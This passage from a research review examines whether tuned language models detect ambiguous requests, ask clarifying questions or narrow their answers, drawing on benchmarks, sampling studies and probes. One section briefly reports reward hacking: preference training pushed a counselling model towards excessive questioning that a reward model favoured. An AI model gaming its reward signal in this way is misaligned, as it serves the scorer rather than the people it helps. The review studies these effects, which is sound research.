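The results for clarifications were worse. The rate rose from 0% to 1.16%, at most 13 questions, and κ was −1.65. The formula gives about that value when none of a model's clarifications falls on a turn where the human supporter asked for one. The supporters' choices aren't the only reasonable ones, so some of the model's questions may have been good. But the instruction, which also warned against overuse, did not produce human-like judgement about when to clarify.

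Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tried giving the instruction only when it seemed necessary. They trained a second model, a forecaster, to predict from a user's first message whether the user would later have to correct the assistant, clear something up or ask for more. When the forecaster predicted one of these, they added a prompt telling Llama 3.1 8B to ask an appropriate question. Otherwise they added no prompt.

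They tested this on RIFTS, a set of about 1,700 first messages from real users, some of which called for a question. Tuned models without the added prompt averaged 23.23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from guessing, because they almost always answered without asking. Llama with the selective prompt reached 54.48%. This result somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because a similar forecaster had chosen the test messages, keeping those it was most confident about. On ordinary messages the forecaster was only modestly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.61. But the experiment shows that a tuned model could ask on request, and that it lacked a way to decide when to ask.

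Not all recent models ask too few clarifying questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Is That Clear?* that assistants ask them increasingly often. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) used prompts to have models decide, from a conversation alone, whether a query needed clarifying. In that test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-OSS-20B asked too often, while the older GPT-4o and IBM's smaller Granite models asked too rarely.

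*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested models as agents on long office tasks in which they could ask for help. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude in 23% and Gemini in none. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in fewer sessions (3% compared with 11%), although the models differ in many other ways.

### The effect of what training rewards

Whether preference training makes a model ask more or fewer questions seems to depend on what the training rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a clinical counselling model against a reward model that predicts preferences, adding penalties as unwanted behaviours appeared. One penalty is for replies that ask two or more distinct questions at once. Preference training apparently pushed this model towards asking too many questions, presumably because the reward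 model rated inquisitive replies highly.

Later reinforcement learning on checkable answers seems to have the opposite effect. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary fact from maths and logic problems, so that the best response was to ask for it, give a conditional answer or decline. Their scale ranks asking highest and unsupported answers lowest. Qwen3-8B scored 22.81 after supervised fine-tuning, then 8.66 after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to complete problems. Qwen3-14B fell from 29.20 to 5.29. Meanwhile, the 8B model's accuracy on ordinary school maths rose from 83.69% to 93.85%.

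This training used PPO, as did one of the Archangel models, but it involved no preferences. The reward came from checking the final answer, so a model that asked for a missing number got none. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found a similar effect on refusals. Standard training of this kind could cut the rate at which models declined to answer unanswerable maths problems by more than 80%. Declining is different from asking, but both require a model to act on the fact that something is missing. A low rate of asking in a model released in 2026 may therefore come from this later stage, from preference training or from both, and we can't tell which from the finished model alone.

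### The missing repetition on open models

The experiment would now be much easier to run properly because some models have a public checkpoint after each training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists such models, including four sizes of OLMo 2, two of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 8B and Zephyr, whose recipe Shaikh and colleagues followed. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment on them.

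In studies of other habits that used such checkpoints, preference training reduced one habit and increased another. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measured goal displacement, in which advice drifts away from what the person was trying to achieve. In OLMo 2 7B, one type occurred in 52.3% of cases both before and after SFT, then fell to 13.8% after DPO. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested how far models shift towards an opinion the user has stated. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the shift grew from +19 to +42, with the sharpest rise at the DPO stage. Given these results, preference training could plausibly have a large effect on asking too, but they don't show whether asking would rise or fall.

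A repetition would need to test the untuned model as well as the tuned ones, under the same prompt, and give them far more than 34 chances to ask. Getting these from emotional support transcripts would take a lot of text, since people ask for clarification on about one turn in thirty. A thousand requests, half ambiguous and half clear, would give hundreds of chances and show whether a model that asks less after DPO has stopped asking needless questions or necessary ones. Testing Zephyr or Tülu 3 alongside OLMo 3 would also help, because OLMo 3's mid-training included assistant-style text.

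## One reading or many: the spread of answers before and after tuning

A model that never asks which Rochester the user means may still be unsure. Repeated sampling can reveal this, because the model may give different answers to the same question. The theory above predicts that a base model will divide its answers among the readings and that preference training will make it favour one. Several studies have compared base and tuned models by sampling, but most used unambiguous questions.

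### Ten answers to one question

In the earlier example, the base model lists New York colleges in six answers out of ten and Minnesota colleges in four. Suppose its tuned version lists New York colleges all ten times. Researchers measure this spread by grouping equivalent answers and computing the entropy over the groups, as INTENT-SIM does for simulated users. The base model's entropy is 0.97 bits and the tuned model's is 0.

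In any single conversation, both models pick one reading of the request without saying so, but the tuned model picks the same reading every time because its distribution of answers has narrowed.

Narrowing doesn't have to hurt users. If 60% of them mean New York, the tuned model gives the right list 60% of the time, and the base model 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. But with the base model, a developer could sample a few answers and have the system ask the user which they mean whenever the answers conflict. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) shows how this check fails when a model settles on one interpretation, because its answers then agree and it looks certain. For a tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 12B, estimated uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on questions the model answered wrongly.

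Ten samples are also too few to reliably reveal rarer readings. A model that gives Minnesota a 10% probability will produce ten New York lists in a row 35% of the time. If it gives Minnesota 40%, the chance is 0.6%.

The number of answer clusters can also differ from the number of readings. If the tuned model listed the colleges of both cities every time, its ten answers would form one cluster and its entropy would again be 0, though every user would get the right list. Different readings can also share an answer. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives a question about Popeye whose readings all have the same answer, and one about the Memphis Belle where the model gave the same answer to readings that needed different ones. A model may also lack the knowledge to act on a second reading. According to *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), larger models tend to produce more of the valid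 answers to an ambiguous question.

### Differences of wording

The largest reported drop in variety comes from *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), which sampled ten answers to each of the first 200 questions in TruthfulQA. Answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B fell into 9.26 clusters per question on average, compared with 3.58 for the tuned instruct version. All ten answers fell into one cluster for 1% of the questions with the base model and 28.5% with the instruct model.

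These clusters reflect wording, so two answers that make the same point in different words can end up in different clusters. Liu split each answer into pairs of adjacent characters and merged two answers if at least 40% of all the pairs found in either one appeared in both. On the full set of 790 questions, Liu also grouped the tuned model's answers by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For 322 questions, the answers varied in wording but shared one meaning. All the comparisons between base and tuned models used the wording measure, so it is unknown how much the base model's answers varied in meaning.

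Answer length matters too, since longer texts have more room to differ. Liu usually cut answers off at 40 tokens. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens increased the instruct model's number of clusters from 3.02 to 8.30, not far below the base model's figure with short answers.

Grouping answers by meaning can also give results that depend on the embedding model. Liu compared two embedding models on 50 questions, and with both, the answers to most questions fell into a single cluster. But the correlation between their cluster counts was only 0.033, so the two models mostly differed on which questions had varied answers. Liu takes the similar overall result as a sign of robustness, but a measure that depends this much on the embedding model is of little use for deciding whether a particular request is ambiguous.

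The TruthfulQA questions are also unambiguous. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the model answered all ten times that they pass through harmlessly. When asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, it gave the popular misquotation "The British are coming!" in some answers and the more historical "The Regulars are coming out" in others, but these are competing answers to the same reading of the question.

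### Variety and quality

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, gave the base and instruct versions of Llama-3-8B open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They sampled ten outputs per prompt from each model and counted the clusters of meaning among them. The base model averaged 8.13 clusters and the instruct model 2.58. A separate reward model gave the base model's outputs an average score of 1.28 and the instruct model's 7.62.

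The low score suggests that much of the base model's variety was noise, since an answer that drifts into an unrelated web page forms its own cluster, just as an answer to a second reading does. But the score also penalizes a base model for not writing like an assistant, so we can't use it to estimate what share was noise. Wang and colleagues then built a system that switches between the two models word by word. It improved a combined measure of diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest alternative, so at least part of the base model's variety is compatible with good answers.

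### Sentences known to be ambiguous

The most direct test used translation, because a translator usually has to choose one reading. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,414 ambiguous Chinese sentences and 3,298 similar ones with a single meaning. They sampled 50 English translations per sentence from base and instruct versions of Qwen models. To group the translations, they trained a classifier on 200,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 had labelled as equivalent or not. The classifier compares meaning far better than a count of shared characters does.

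The sentence 保护主人的猫 can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The table gives the share of translations with each meaning. The base models' figures don't add up to 100% because Mo and colleagues left out noisy translations and smaller clusters.

| Model | Base: cat protects owner | Base: protect the cat | Instruct: cat protects owner | Instruct: protect the cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
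| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 42% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 46% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4% | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4% | 86% | 0% | 100% |

The two smaller base models came close to the six-to-four case, and their instruct versions gave one reading every time. The larger base models already strongly preferred one reading, and after tuning they no longer gave the other.

A tuned model doesn't always favour the same reading as its base model. One ambiguous phrase can mean "all sealed packages" or "a fully sealed package". The Qwen3 14B base model chose the first reading 70% of the time and the second 24%, while its instruct version chose the second 96% of the time. If tuning had only sharpened the base model's preferences, the instruct version would have chosen the first reading even more often than the base model did.

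Base models settle on one reading of some ambiguous sentences. Given a sentence that could mean either "it protects the weak" or "it's the weak that protect it", every base model produced the first translation at least 92% of the time. This is probably a sensible guess about what the writer meant, because people write about protecting the weak far more often than about the weak protecting others.

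Mo and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations, but they also report averages. For Qwen3 8B, the base model's average entropy was 1.32 on ambiguous sentences and 1.07 on clear ones, compared with 0.41 and 0.31 for the instruct model. The base model therefore varied more on clear sentences than the instruct model did on ambiguous ones, and most of its variety was noise unrelated to ambiguity.

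Mo and colleagues point out that the entropy gap between ambiguous and clear sentences is wider in base models (0.25 against 0.10 here). The gap isn't wider relative to each model's own entropy, though. Across the five pairs of base and instruct models, ambiguity raised entropy by 19% to 24% before tuning and by 16% to 33% after. Tuning seems to have reduced variety of every kind by a similar proportion. Base models did more often give the ambiguous sentence higher entropy than its clear partner, but ties may explain some of that difference. When a tuned model gives 50 equivalent translations of each sentence, neither sentence has the higher entropy.

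The near-even splits in repeated answers became 100 to 0 after tuning, as the suppression hypothesis predicts. Base models are still poor detectors of ambiguity, because their answers are noisy and may vary even when a request is clear.

### Which training stage narrows the answers

Liu followed two model families through their training stages and attributes the narrowing to DPO. In the family that ends in Zephyr, the number of clusters fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 in the base model to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO. The share of questions with a single cluster rose mainly at the DPO stage, from 1.5% to 4.0% (three questions to eight). In the Tülu 3 family, the number of clusters was 9.46 before tuning, 9.02 after SFT and 9.31 at the end, so tuning had almost no lasting effect on it.

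*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared a "Think" model and an "Instruct" model that went through the same three stages. The Think model lost the variety in its answers during SFT, while the Instruct model kept some that DPO then removed. The training data and recipe evidently matter more than the name of the stage.

### Predicting what people do

If 60% of people who ask about Rochester mean the one in New York, a model that predicts its users accurately should give that reading a probability near 0.6. Two studies from 2026 tested whether a model's probabilities stay close to people's behaviour after tuning, though neither used unclear requests.

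Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected 25.9 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured the probability each model gave to each person's actual response. Instruction-tuned models did worse than their base models, by 0.11 standard deviations on average. This gap is small, but it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, and some of the largest gaps were in experiments on how people process language. Tuning did more than make the models surer of the same choices, because it also changed how often their top choice matched people's.

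*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining. The base model's predicted probabilities correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. But tuned models did better about four times as often as base models in one-shot games, and about twice as often in simple lotteries. They were also ahead in the first round of the longer games, when the players had no history. Shapira and colleagues suggest that tuning moves predictions towards what people ought to do, which helps when people behave that way.

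A user's first message also comes without any history. If the parallel holds, tuning might improve a model's guesses about what an opening request means but worsen its later guesses, when the user's meaning depends on earlier turns.

### Several readings in one response

A tuned model may vary less between samples because each answer contains more. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested this with Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, sampling five answers to each. The chat version's answers shared about twice as much vocabulary with one another as the base model's did, and were eleven times as long. The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", while the chat version presented both sides much more often. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different samples express different views, to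 Overton pluralism, where one response covers the range of reasonable views.

They also checked whether tuning had removed useful content. On 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 judged how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of it also appeared in the chat version's answer. The base-model answers with the most content missing from the chat version's tended to be unhelpful. By this measure, tuning had mostly removed unhelpful content and combined the rest into a single answer.

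That may not carry over to ambiguous requests. People who disagree about a controversial question usually understand it in the same way, and a model that presents both sides of an argument won't necessarily check whether there is more than one Rochester. The Qwen models had little chance to do this in translation, because the prompt left room for only one version. So Mo and colleagues' results show that the range of readings narrowed, but not what the same models would do in a free-form answer.

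Asking for several answers in one response can restore variety that separate samples lack, because the model can take its earlier answers into account. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), West and Potts asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The tuned versions strongly favoured 7, which was also the base model's most common choice, though by a much smaller margin. When each reply had to contain ten numbers, the tuned versions spread their choices more evenly than when asked for one, and three of the four tuned 70B versions did so more evenly than the base model.

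Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, likewise found that a model that wrote out its interpretations one after another gave more varied answers than separate samples did. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) tested two current tuned models on 90 ambiguous database questions. Three separate samples per question covered every reading for only 31 questions with one model and 24 with the other.

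### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* suggests that a tuned model may keep information about the alternatives that its samples don't show. When told to output A 70% of the time and B 30%, GPT-4o wrote A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution, it gave the right shares, though this was easy because the prompt had already stated them.

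The stronger evidence comes from 100 opinion-survey questions, where GPT-4o had to estimate how the American public had answered. The study measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the real results. The error was 0.46 when GPT-4o answered as one simulated respondent at a time, and 0.22 when it estimated the whole distribution in a single call.

On the same scale, a model that always lists New York colleges when 40% of users mean Minnesota has an error of 0.4. It might do much better if asked what share of users mean each city.

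## Ambiguity that models detect but do not mention

A model that always picks one reading may still be able to report, if asked, that others exist, just as GPT-4o could describe survey answers that it sampled badly. Su and Cardie tested this by having ten tuned models both judge and answer the same 1,000 AmbigQA questions. The judging prompt defined an ambiguous question and asked for a verdict, an explanation and a list of interpretations. When the models answered the questions, Su and Cardie used GPT-5-nano to label whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

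### Verdicts on ambiguity

The first three columns of figures show how often each model called a question ambiguous. The rewritten questions are the ambiguous ones made specific enough to have a single reading. The last two columns show how often the model asked a clarifying question when it was supposed to answer.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Called ambiguous: rewritten questions | Asked: ambiguous questions | Asked: clear questions |
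|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 65.4% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 5.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 55.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 47.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 47.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 37.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 61.5% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
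| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 49.4% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% | 0.3% | 0% |

Eight of the ten models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, but they also called 41% to 68% of the clear questions ambiguous. Each model's average accuracy across the two groups was between 51% and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two Qwen models, the rates at which they called ambiguous and clear questions ambiguous differed by less than five points, which could be chance.

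GPT-4 and GPT-4o distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones about equally well. Their d′, the measure that Laubrock used for authorship judgments, is about 0.53 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 looks like the worst at recognising ambiguity because it calls questions "ambiguous" much less often, and it hardly ever did so for clear questions.

Some of the supposedly clear questions may have a second reading that the annotators missed, so the models may be slightly better than these figures suggest. That explanation is weaker for the rewritten questions, which were meant to have only one reading. GPT-4o still called 65% of them ambiguous.

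I would call this weak recognition. The better models flag ambiguous questions more often than clear ones, and the gap is too large to be chance. But a single judgment is an unreliable guide to whether a particular question is ambiguous. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so for about 62% of the clear ones, so it may have been better off ignoring its own judgments.

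For the ambiguous questions that they judged correctly, models also attributed the ambiguity to shared names more often than people did, and to unclear scope less often. For example, the scope of "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is unclear because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle.

### Why the models rarely asked

No model asked for clarification on more than 5.4% of the questions in either group. Haiku asked most often, but it asked as often about clear questions as about ambiguous ones. Only Sonnet asked noticeably more often when the question was ambiguous, and it did so for about 13 of 575 ambiguous questions and one of 425 clear ones.

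These rates partly reflect the set-up, since the prompt told the models to answer. Answers that listed both readings or stated an assumption also counted as ordinary answers, because they contained no question to the user. The experiment therefore shows that the models seldom asked, but not how often they silently chose one reading.

GPT-5-nano's labels also contain errors. It labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to clear questions as containing an answer and none as containing a refusal or clarifying question, but it labeled only 93.4% as containing an answer and nothing else. Under the label definitions, those two figures should match. The 6.1-point gap is larger than any of the rates of asking clarifying questions.

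Models ask for clarification much more often when the prompt offers asking as an option. Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *FinInteract*, tested models on 173 ambiguous questions about company accounts. One was about Meta's operating income, which was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its apps segment. The models could search, ask a simulated user a yes-or-no question, or answer. GPT-4o asked the user a question on 99.4% of these items, compared with 0.5% of Su and Cardie's ambiguous ones. GPT-5 did so on 98.8%, and Qwen3 models on 15% to 72%.

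Every question in *FinInteract* is ambiguous, so these rates don't measure whether the models would also ask for clarification when a question is clear. Being able to ask did not always improve accuracy. GPT-4o got 12.1% of the answers right when it could only search, and 4.6% when it could also ask. GPT-5 improved from 6.4% to 20.2% with the option to ask, but reached 95.4% when the prompt stated the intended reading.

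In Su and Cardie's experiment, models asked for clarification even less often when the prompt included Wikipedia passages about the question. The average rate on ambiguous questions fell from 1.2% to 0.4%. Su and Cardie think the passages mainly signal that a question can be answered. But the passages slightly improved the models' judgments of which questions were ambiguous. On average, the models called 38% of clear questions ambiguous, down from 49%, and 59% of ambiguous ones, down from 62%. Haiku also became better at choosing when to ask. Its rate of asking fell from 5.4% to 0.5% on clear questions, but only from 4.9% to 2.4% on ambiguous ones.

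Kuhn and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap in text-davinci-002. Su and Cardie, like others, suspect that training models to give highly rated answers causes it, but they tested only tuned models, so their results can't confirm or rule this out. The models they tested are also not the newest, and GPT-5's behaviour on company accounts suggests that later models may be more willing to ask for clarification.

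In an older test, models scored lower at recognizing ambiguity. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT and four models built on Llama 2 on eight kinds of unclear query. Average accuracy at telling ambiguous queries from clear ones ranged from 46% to 54%, and the Llama-based models tended to call most queries ambiguous. ChatGPT scored lowest, 38%, on puzzles taken from Tamkin and colleagues' test of task ambiguity, mostly because it missed the ambiguity. The paper suggests that SFT and RLHF had trained it to answer everything. Most of Su and Cardie's models scored higher, 60% to 80%, on ambiguous questions, but the two studies largely agree once clear questions wrongly called ambiguous are also counted. *CLAMBER*'s results conflict more sharply with studies that measure models' internal activity instead of what they say.

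### What a linear probe measures

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, about 4,000 of them in Mistral 7B, and updates the list at every layer, the successive steps of its computation. A linear probe takes the list z at one layer and calculates

p(ambiguous) = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b),

where σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit questions they have already labelled, and then test the probe on new ones. The language model itself doesn't change.

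A probe this simple can't do much reasoning itself, so if it separates ambiguous from clear questions, the model must already represent them differently. The difference may not be ambiguity, because a probe will use anything that distinguishes the two groups, including the length of the question. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model acts on the information. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) points out that a model whose states reveal humour very reliably does not necessarily write funnier replies.

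### The ambiguity neurons

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They took ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on time or place. The clear questions were more specific versions of the ambiguous ones. For example, adding "in Russia" made "Who was the president in 1989?" clear. The researchers averaged each model's activations over all the tokens in a question, then trained the probes on 400 questions of each type and tested them on 1,000 of each.

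The probes were right 91% to 97% of the time. With CLAM's prompt, the same models were right 48% to 60% of the time, and with *CLAMBER*'s simplest prompt, 50% to 55%. This is the clearest evidence that models can represent ambiguity without reporting it.

To find where the signal was, Zhang and colleagues ranked the entries in the list, which they call neurons, by the size of the probe's weight on each. They added random noise to the top-ranked neurons and measured the probe's accuracy. Accuracy fell most sharply after they disturbed one neuron in Mistral and Gemma, and three in Llama. The same neurons ranked highest with both datasets. New probes that used only these neurons were still right 89% to 97% of the time.

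Probes trained on one dataset also worked on the other. To check for false alarms, Zhang and colleagues tried the probes on 1,000 trivia questions, most of them clear, and the probes correctly labelled 89% to 99% as clear.

Mistral 7B's apparent ambiguity detector, neuron 2070, has another function. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already identified it as a neuron that takes on enormous values. These values appear on only a few tokens, such as the first one or a full stop, and stay nearly constant regardless of the text. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that when a prompt opens with the model's special start marker, as chat prompts usually do, Mistral's enormous value occurs on that marker.

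Averaging over tokens could turn such a constant into a measure of length. If the neuron's activation is 300 on the start marker and about 0 on every other token, its average is about 30 for a question of 10 tokens and about 20 for one of 15. A rewrite that adds "in Russia" is longer than the original, so a probe could label short questions ambiguous and long ones clear without detecting any ambiguity. It would also label trivia questions clear, since they tend to be long because their writers pack in clues.

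This inference from separate studies may explain only part of the accuracy, and only in Mistral. But it would fit another of Zhang and colleagues' results, that accuracy levelled off before the fifth layer and passed 90% in Gemma by the second. A model has done very little processing by then. Comparing clear and ambiguous questions of equal length would help settle the matter.

### What happens when researchers activate the neurons

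Zhang and colleagues also changed the neurons directly to see whether the models' behaviour would follow. They took 100 ambiguous questions that a model had declined to answer or had asked about, and 100 clear questions, and found the main direction in which its internal states differed between the two groups. They then added a multiple of that direction while the model processed new questions:

new state = old state + α × direction,

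where α sets the strength. In one version they changed only the ambiguity neurons.

On 500 ambiguous AmbigQA questions that each model had answered directly, changing only Llama's three neurons stopped it from giving a direct answer to 52%. Changing one neuron did the same for 18% of the questions in Mistral and 13% in Gemma. Changing every neuron raised the figures to 63% for Llama, 69% for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. On ambiguous questions that the models had originally declined, the reverse change made Llama answer 56% of the time, Mistral 20% and Gemma 18%.

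The neurons therefore influence whether a model answers, but the new responses don't show much awareness of ambiguity. Llama originally named "Baby Shark Dance" when asked for the most-viewed video on YouTube, but after the change it replied that it couldn't search for a specific video. Gemma said it had no access to real-time information when asked who the prime minister of Iraq was. Only Mistral's published example mentioned that the answer depended on context, and none of the three included a question for the user. The model that scored the responses accepted all of them as suitable abstentions.

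Zhang and colleagues did not steer the models on clear questions, because they intended the method only for questions that the probe had flagged. So we don't know whether the same change would make a model decline clear questions too. It might, particularly if the neurons have a more basic function. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations to zero in Llama 2 7B, its average accuracy on a group of standard tests fell from 69% to 37%.

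### Changing a single word

In a tighter comparison, the two sentences differ by one word and are almost the same length. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" has two readings, while "The man saw the woman with the book" has only one sensible reading, because people don't see with books. Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, asked four tuned models whether sentences like these were ambiguous. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 53%, and Gemma scored highest by answering yes for nearly every sentence.

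They then trained probes on 142 variations of the telescope sentence, using Llama 3 and Gemma. From the fifth layer on, probes on the last noun or the final punctuation mark were right at least 90% of the time. Probes on the first noun and the verb were right only 60% to 70% of the time. These models process text from left to right, so their activations at the verb can't reflect whether the last noun is "telescope" or "book". The lower scores therefore roughly show how well a probe does without that noun.

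Probes at the end of the prompt, where the model starts its reply, reached 85% to 90% from the twelfth layer on. The information about ambiguity was evidently present where the model could have used it.

Length can't explain this result, but the probe may have learned a narrower distinction than ambiguity. For this sentence, separating the two groups mostly requires distinguishing things people see with from things they don't. Karamolegkou and colleagues also suspect memorisation, since the telescope sentence is a textbook example that probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

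### Was the signal there before tuning?

All the probes so far use tuned models, so they can show that a signal is present but not whether it came from pretraining or tuning. The only probe for ambiguity in matched base and tuned models appears to be in an appendix to *FinInteract*, and it tests for the type of ambiguity, not whether a question is ambiguous.

Wang and colleagues tested probes on Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.5-35B. The probes classified whether a question was unclear about which part of a company it meant, as with Meta, or about which definition of a financial measure. *FinInteract* has 94 questions of the first type and 63 of the second, so always guessing the first would be right 60% of the time. Probes on the tuned models were right 80% of the time, while those on the base versions peaked at 71% and 74%.

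Base models therefore seem to contain some of this information before any tuning. The improvement after tuning is hard to interpret. If the probes covered all 157 questions, the improvement is 9 to 14 questions. The results are for the best of more than 40 layers, which inflates every figure. A probe might also pick up the type from the wording alone, because questions about operating income and questions about growth rates use different words.

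Wang and colleagues say they have not ruled this out, and they list a classifier that sees only the text among the checks still to do. *Structured but Silent* (2026) shows that such a check is practical. It tested whether Llama 3.1 8B's internal states reveal what capability a query calls for, using 220 queries with misleading wording. Probes of those states were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that saw only the text.

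Experiments with made-up words give further evidence that prediction alone can teach a model to separate meanings. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small models from scratch on recipes or children's stories. In some versions of the text, they replaced two unrelated words, such as "structure" and "marmelade", with one invented word, "structalade". The models' internal states came to reflect which meaning fit the context. When the invented word covered two similar things, such as "papango" for mango and papaya, the states stayed general. But working out a word's meaning from context is easier than noticing that a user's question gives too little context to do so.

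*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed OLMo 2 7B after each stage of training for a different ability, keeping track of information given earlier in the prompt. The probe's accuracy rose from 79% in the base model to 95% after SFT, then barely changed. The paper cautions that this doesn't establish when the representation formed, since SFT may only have made existing information easier to decode.

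The paper also followed an Olmo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The model's accuracy at recalling the information fell from 59% to 51%, while the probe's accuracy showed no clear trend. A similar result on ambiguous requests would fit the suppression hypothesis.

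## Training models to ask

Probes don't show whether a model can act on the information in its internal states. Researchers have tested this more directly by training models to ask clarifying questions. If the ability is latent, a few dozen examples should be enough to teach a model to use it. It also matters whether the model then asks about kinds of ambiguity that were missing from its training, and whether it asks more often only when a request is ambiguous or in response to every request.

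Only training that starts from a base model directly tests what the model learned in pretraining. A tuned model has already been trained on many assistant conversations, so an ability it picks up quickly could come from pretraining or from that earlier tuning. Most published experiments start from tuned models.

### Rating a question by the answer it leads to

The main exception is *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, in which Zhang and colleagues started from the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They avoided the tuned versions because those had already been trained on the search questions they wanted to use. Several annotators had answered each question, so it could have more than one accepted answer. One example in the paper is "Who is the highest paid football player?", which GPT-4 answered for soccer and Gemini for American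 football.

In the first stage, SFT, the models learned from clarifying questions that GPT-4 had written for 8,000 search questions. The second stage was preference training:

1. The SFT model wrote six clarifying questions for a search question.
2. For each accepted answer, a simulated user who wanted that answer replied to each clarifying question.
3. Another fine-tuned copy of the model read the exchange and answered the search question.
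4. Each clarifying question received a score:

score = users who got the answer they wanted / all simulated users

5. DPO trained the model towards the higher-scoring question in each pair.

A question therefore gets credit for the answer it leads to, which raters can't judge if they see only the first reply. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran the preference stage with ratings from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The table shows F1 between the answers users received and the accepted answers.

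| First reply | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Question, SFT only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Question, ratings of the first reply | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Question, ratings of the outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Rating the outcome improved F1 by 4.4 to 5.6 points over rating the first reply. But the gain was larger on questions with only one accepted answer (6.7 to 7.3 points) than on ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5.0). If the models had mainly become better at resolving ambiguity, the gain should have been larger on the ambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear. The simulated user has access to the answer, so its replies may also contain hints. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow down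 the possibilities without stating it.

### Did the base models learn when to ask?

The models in the table's last three rows always ask a question, even when the request is clear. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions that could either ask or answer. This training favored a clarifying question if it satisfied more of the simulated users than a direct answer did, and the direct answer otherwise.

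The Llama 2 version asked for clarification on about 56% of the test questions. It correctly chose whether to ask or answer 53.7% of the time. Since 1,172 of the 1,960 test questions were ambiguous, these figures imply that it asked for clarification on about 58% of the ambiguous questions and 53% of the clear ones. The same calculation gives 59% and 54% for Llama 3, and 64% and 60% for Gemma, so these models had mostly learned to ask more.

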